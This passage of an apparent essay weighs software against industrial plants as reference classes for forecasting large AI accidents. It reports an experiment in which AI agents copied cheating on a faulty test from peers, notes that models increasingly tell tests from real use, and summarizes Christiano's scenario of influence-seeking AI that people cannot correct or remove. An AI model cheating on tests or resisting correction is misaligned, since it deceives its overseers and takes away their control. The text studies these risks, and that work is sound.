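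This is contagion, not a common-mode failure, because most of the agents would have followed the rule if their neighbours had. The agents in the networks ran the same model and faced the same faulty test, but that was not enough to make them fail. In separate trials with large teams and an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. The spread also does not require every agent to run the same product, since an accepted cheat increased cheating in all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two models from other developers.

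Contagion takes time to spread, so people can interrupt it. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks reached only 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. Mixing models might also help, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a buyer cannot assume that one supplier's agents will resist cheating in every setting.

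The network result overstates contagion somewhat. In each network, the planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the first round, so most of that early cheating must have had another source. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been one source. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Sixteen thousand of the 20,111 agents ran the same model, every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

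There is some evidence of the same process outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so this shared tendency may partly explain what looks like contagion.

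## Whether software is a closer reference class for AI than industrial plants

The fleet-wide AI failures on record did too little harm to show how severe an AI accident could be, so a forecaster still has to borrow another technology's record. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) borrowed from software, on the grounds that failures of ordinary programs are close enough to AI to indicate how it might fail. The argument for preferring software to industrial plants has four premises:

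1. Companies deploy AI as many copies of a few models.
2. Copies of a model tend to fail together.
3. Joint failure makes extreme total losses more likely.
4. What has kept software deaths low will not fully protect people from AI failures.

If all four premises are true, AI accidents resemble fleet-wide software faults more than plant accidents, and their severity has a heavier tail. The premise about deaths is the weakest, but a forecaster interested only in financial losses does not need it.

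### Copies, joint failures and money

By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A few companies supply most of these systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that this concentration could lead to correlated losses. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, has given a similar warning, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*.

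How many of a model's customers a fault affects depends on where the fault is. A bank and a school may give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions, so a fault in the bank's instructions affects only the bank, but a fault in the model affects both. Still, a provider can change the model for both in an afternoon, much faster than a chemical company can rebuild all its plants.

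Copies of the same software have already failed together, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. Joint failure raises the chance of losses larger than any one copy could cause, and insurers worry about this risk. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss caused by one company's AI agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an upstream failure.

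A thousand losses of $100 million each would total $100 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also puts direct losses at $100 billion in a severe scenario, about 18 times the usual estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, stresses that the figure is not a forecast. Critics also point out that AIUC, the company behind the study, sells insurance for AI agents. The scenario shows what some insurers fear, but it is not evidence of how likely such a loss is.

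### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

An ordinary program follows written instructions, so copies given the same input normally do the same thing. An AI model's behaviour is learned, and it varies with context and often with chance, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. If failures are mostly random, copies might fail one by one, as industrial plants do.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how random models' errors are. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

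error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If a model fails a pass-or-fail task with probability θ, bias² is θ² and variance is θ(1 − θ). Bias² is also the probability that two copies attempting the task separately both fail. With θ at 30%, the error splits into 9% bias² and 21% variance, and a second copy would fail in 30% of the cases where the first did.

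The best evidence for comparing AI with industrial plants comes from Hägele and colleagues, who found that models' errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

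High variance does not rule out fleet-wide failures, however, because the probability of failure can rise for every copy at once. If a million copies each do one task, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, about 100 fail. If some event, such as a change to a widely used website, raises that chance to 10% for all of them, about 100,000 fail. The total would usually be within about 600 of that figure, because the randomness nearly cancels out across so many copies. This is true even though variance accounts for 90% of the error and nobody could have predicted which copies would fail.

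Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers. They warn that consistent errors could dominate where the training goal is wrong. The ChatGPT update that flattered users is an example, because its training had favoured flattery.

Ordinary software, like AI, can do harm while working exactly as designed, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. CyberCube, a firm that models insurance risks, nonetheless sees such harm as another difference between AI and computer failures and attacks.

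### Whether the protections against deaths will last

Software has killed few people mainly because the most widely copied programs control nothing dangerous and their users have had time to find another way to work. Both are still true of most AI. A chatbot's bad advice can hurt people only if someone acts on it. Providers can also withdraw a model from their own servers much faster than technicians could repair the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT in about a day.

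Withdrawing a model stops its mistakes, but it also leaves everyone who depends on it without the service. If a company replaces 1,000 claims handlers with a model and 50 supervisors, the supervisors can do about 5% of the work when the model is off. Managers will hesitate to switch the model off, especially while they are unsure that anything is wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021). Christiano argued that once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options, and the system could stop them from reversing the change. That is a prediction about AI far more capable than today's.

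AI is also replacing people who used to catch failures, as Stanislav Petrov did when a computer falsely warned of a nuclear attack. A second model can do the checking instead, but Dung and Mai (2025) note that layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Buying the second model from another company may not make its failures less correlated with the first model's. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in pairs from the same model family and 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%.

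There is less evidence on physical control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI systems increasingly control critical infrastructure, and Kolt warns that malfunctions there could be disastrous, but neither counts the systems involved. The premise about deaths is therefore true of some fleets, such as the thousands of driverless cars already in use, but not of others, such as copies of a writing assistant.

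### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how dependence on AI could end in catastrophe. In this account, training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of them might be "influence-seeking", meaning they tend to preserve and expand their own influence. An influence-seeking system that understood the world well enough would also score well, because a good score is a way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

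At first these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. If people are good at correcting small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them. Meanwhile people hand over more work to the systems, until they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". At that point the systems stand to gain more from the influence they would hold after a catastrophe than from behaving as intended.

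Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems respond badly to a local shock and make it worse. This pushes other systems into conditions unlike those in their training, so they fail too, and frightened people also make mistakes. A large effort to reduce dependence on these systems might prevent this, but could be very expensive.

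Much of this sequence is familiar from software. The Microsoft 365 outage also began with a local problem and became a cascade, but nothing in the servers' software worked to stop engineers from restoring the earlier code. For Christiano, the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

*What failure looks like* is a scenario, and Christiano says any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. A cascade of automation failures could also happen without influence-seeking, and the software record would then be a reasonable guide. But no accident in that record involved a system that pursued goals or might resist correction, so the record may understate the risk from AI, and adding more ordinary software accidents would not fix that. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more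 often distinguish tests from real use, which means testers could miss dangerous capabilities. By contrast, CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed a test computer as readily as a customer's.

### Physical hazards and the choice of class

Plants are a better guide to physical hazards, because a forecaster can't use a record of computer outages to estimate how many people a chlorine leak would kill. The software record is more useful for estimating how often many sites fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI model controls 200 chemical plants, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, based on the plant record, of a leak that kills 50 people. If the plants fail independently, there is a leak about every 50 years, and ten in one year is practically impossible. If a tenth of each plant's leaks instead come from a fault that causes leaks at all 200 plants at once, there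 is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of 10,000 deaths. A forecaster could take the figure of 50 deaths per leak from the plant record, but the software record is a better guide to what fraction of leaks would come from a shared fault.

A more general objection is that forecasters can always find a reference class that gives the answer they want. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, gives the example of predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim is the only member of the class of dictators who run small nuclear powers and know what happened to Gaddafi. The essay concludes that every reference class depends on a model of how the world works.

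Using industrial plants as the reference class for AI assumes that AI systems mostly fail separately, while using software assumes that shared faults matter. AI's own failures, though few and mild, fit the second assumption better. However, *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases or a looser resemblance. Software is closer to an analogy because it has only a handful of well-documented fleet-wide accidents. Plants offer many more cases but resemble AI less.

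### Using several classes at once

A forecaster who cannot decide between two classes can average their answers. As an illustration, suppose software gives a 1% chance that an AI accident will exceed some threshold next year, and plants give 0.001%. With equal weights, the result is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.001% = 0.5005%

Software supplies 99.9% of the total. If the plant figure were zero, the answer would still be 0.5%.

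| Weight on software | Weight on plants | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.011% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.002% |

Whether software deserves a weight of 40% or 60% therefore matters little, because it changes the answer only by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster would have to be more than 99% sure that software is the wrong comparison to get close to the plant figure. The software-based estimate of 1% deserves more scrutiny than the weight, because if it should have been 0.1%, the equal-weight answer falls tenfold, to about 0.05%.

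Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same arithmetic to a single argument that may be flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is not. In one example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Doubt could also lower an estimate, but when the estimate is this small, almost any alternative is higher.

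The formula can account for AI that pursues goals or resists correction. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will not fail like ordinary software, and puts the risk at 3% in that case, the 1% estimate rises to 1.2%. The same doubt about the plant estimate would raise it from 0.001% to about 0.3%, so the smaller estimate depends far more on its argument being sound.

Averaging is also easy to abuse. Anyone can invent an alarming class that gives a 50% chance, and a weight of only 2% would add one percentage point to the forecast. Kokotajlo criticises the habit of averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition. Experience also corrects bad weights slowly. If the forecaster starts with equal weights on software, at 1% a year, and the other class, at 0.001% a year, ten years without such an accident would reduce the weight on software only to about 47%.

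In the comments on *Multitudinous outside views*, its author argues that a good causal model is more useful than weights on reference classes. The example of the 200 chemical plants uses such a model instead of averaging the two classes. Its forecast depends mainly on the share of leaks with a common cause, which engineers can investigate before any accident.
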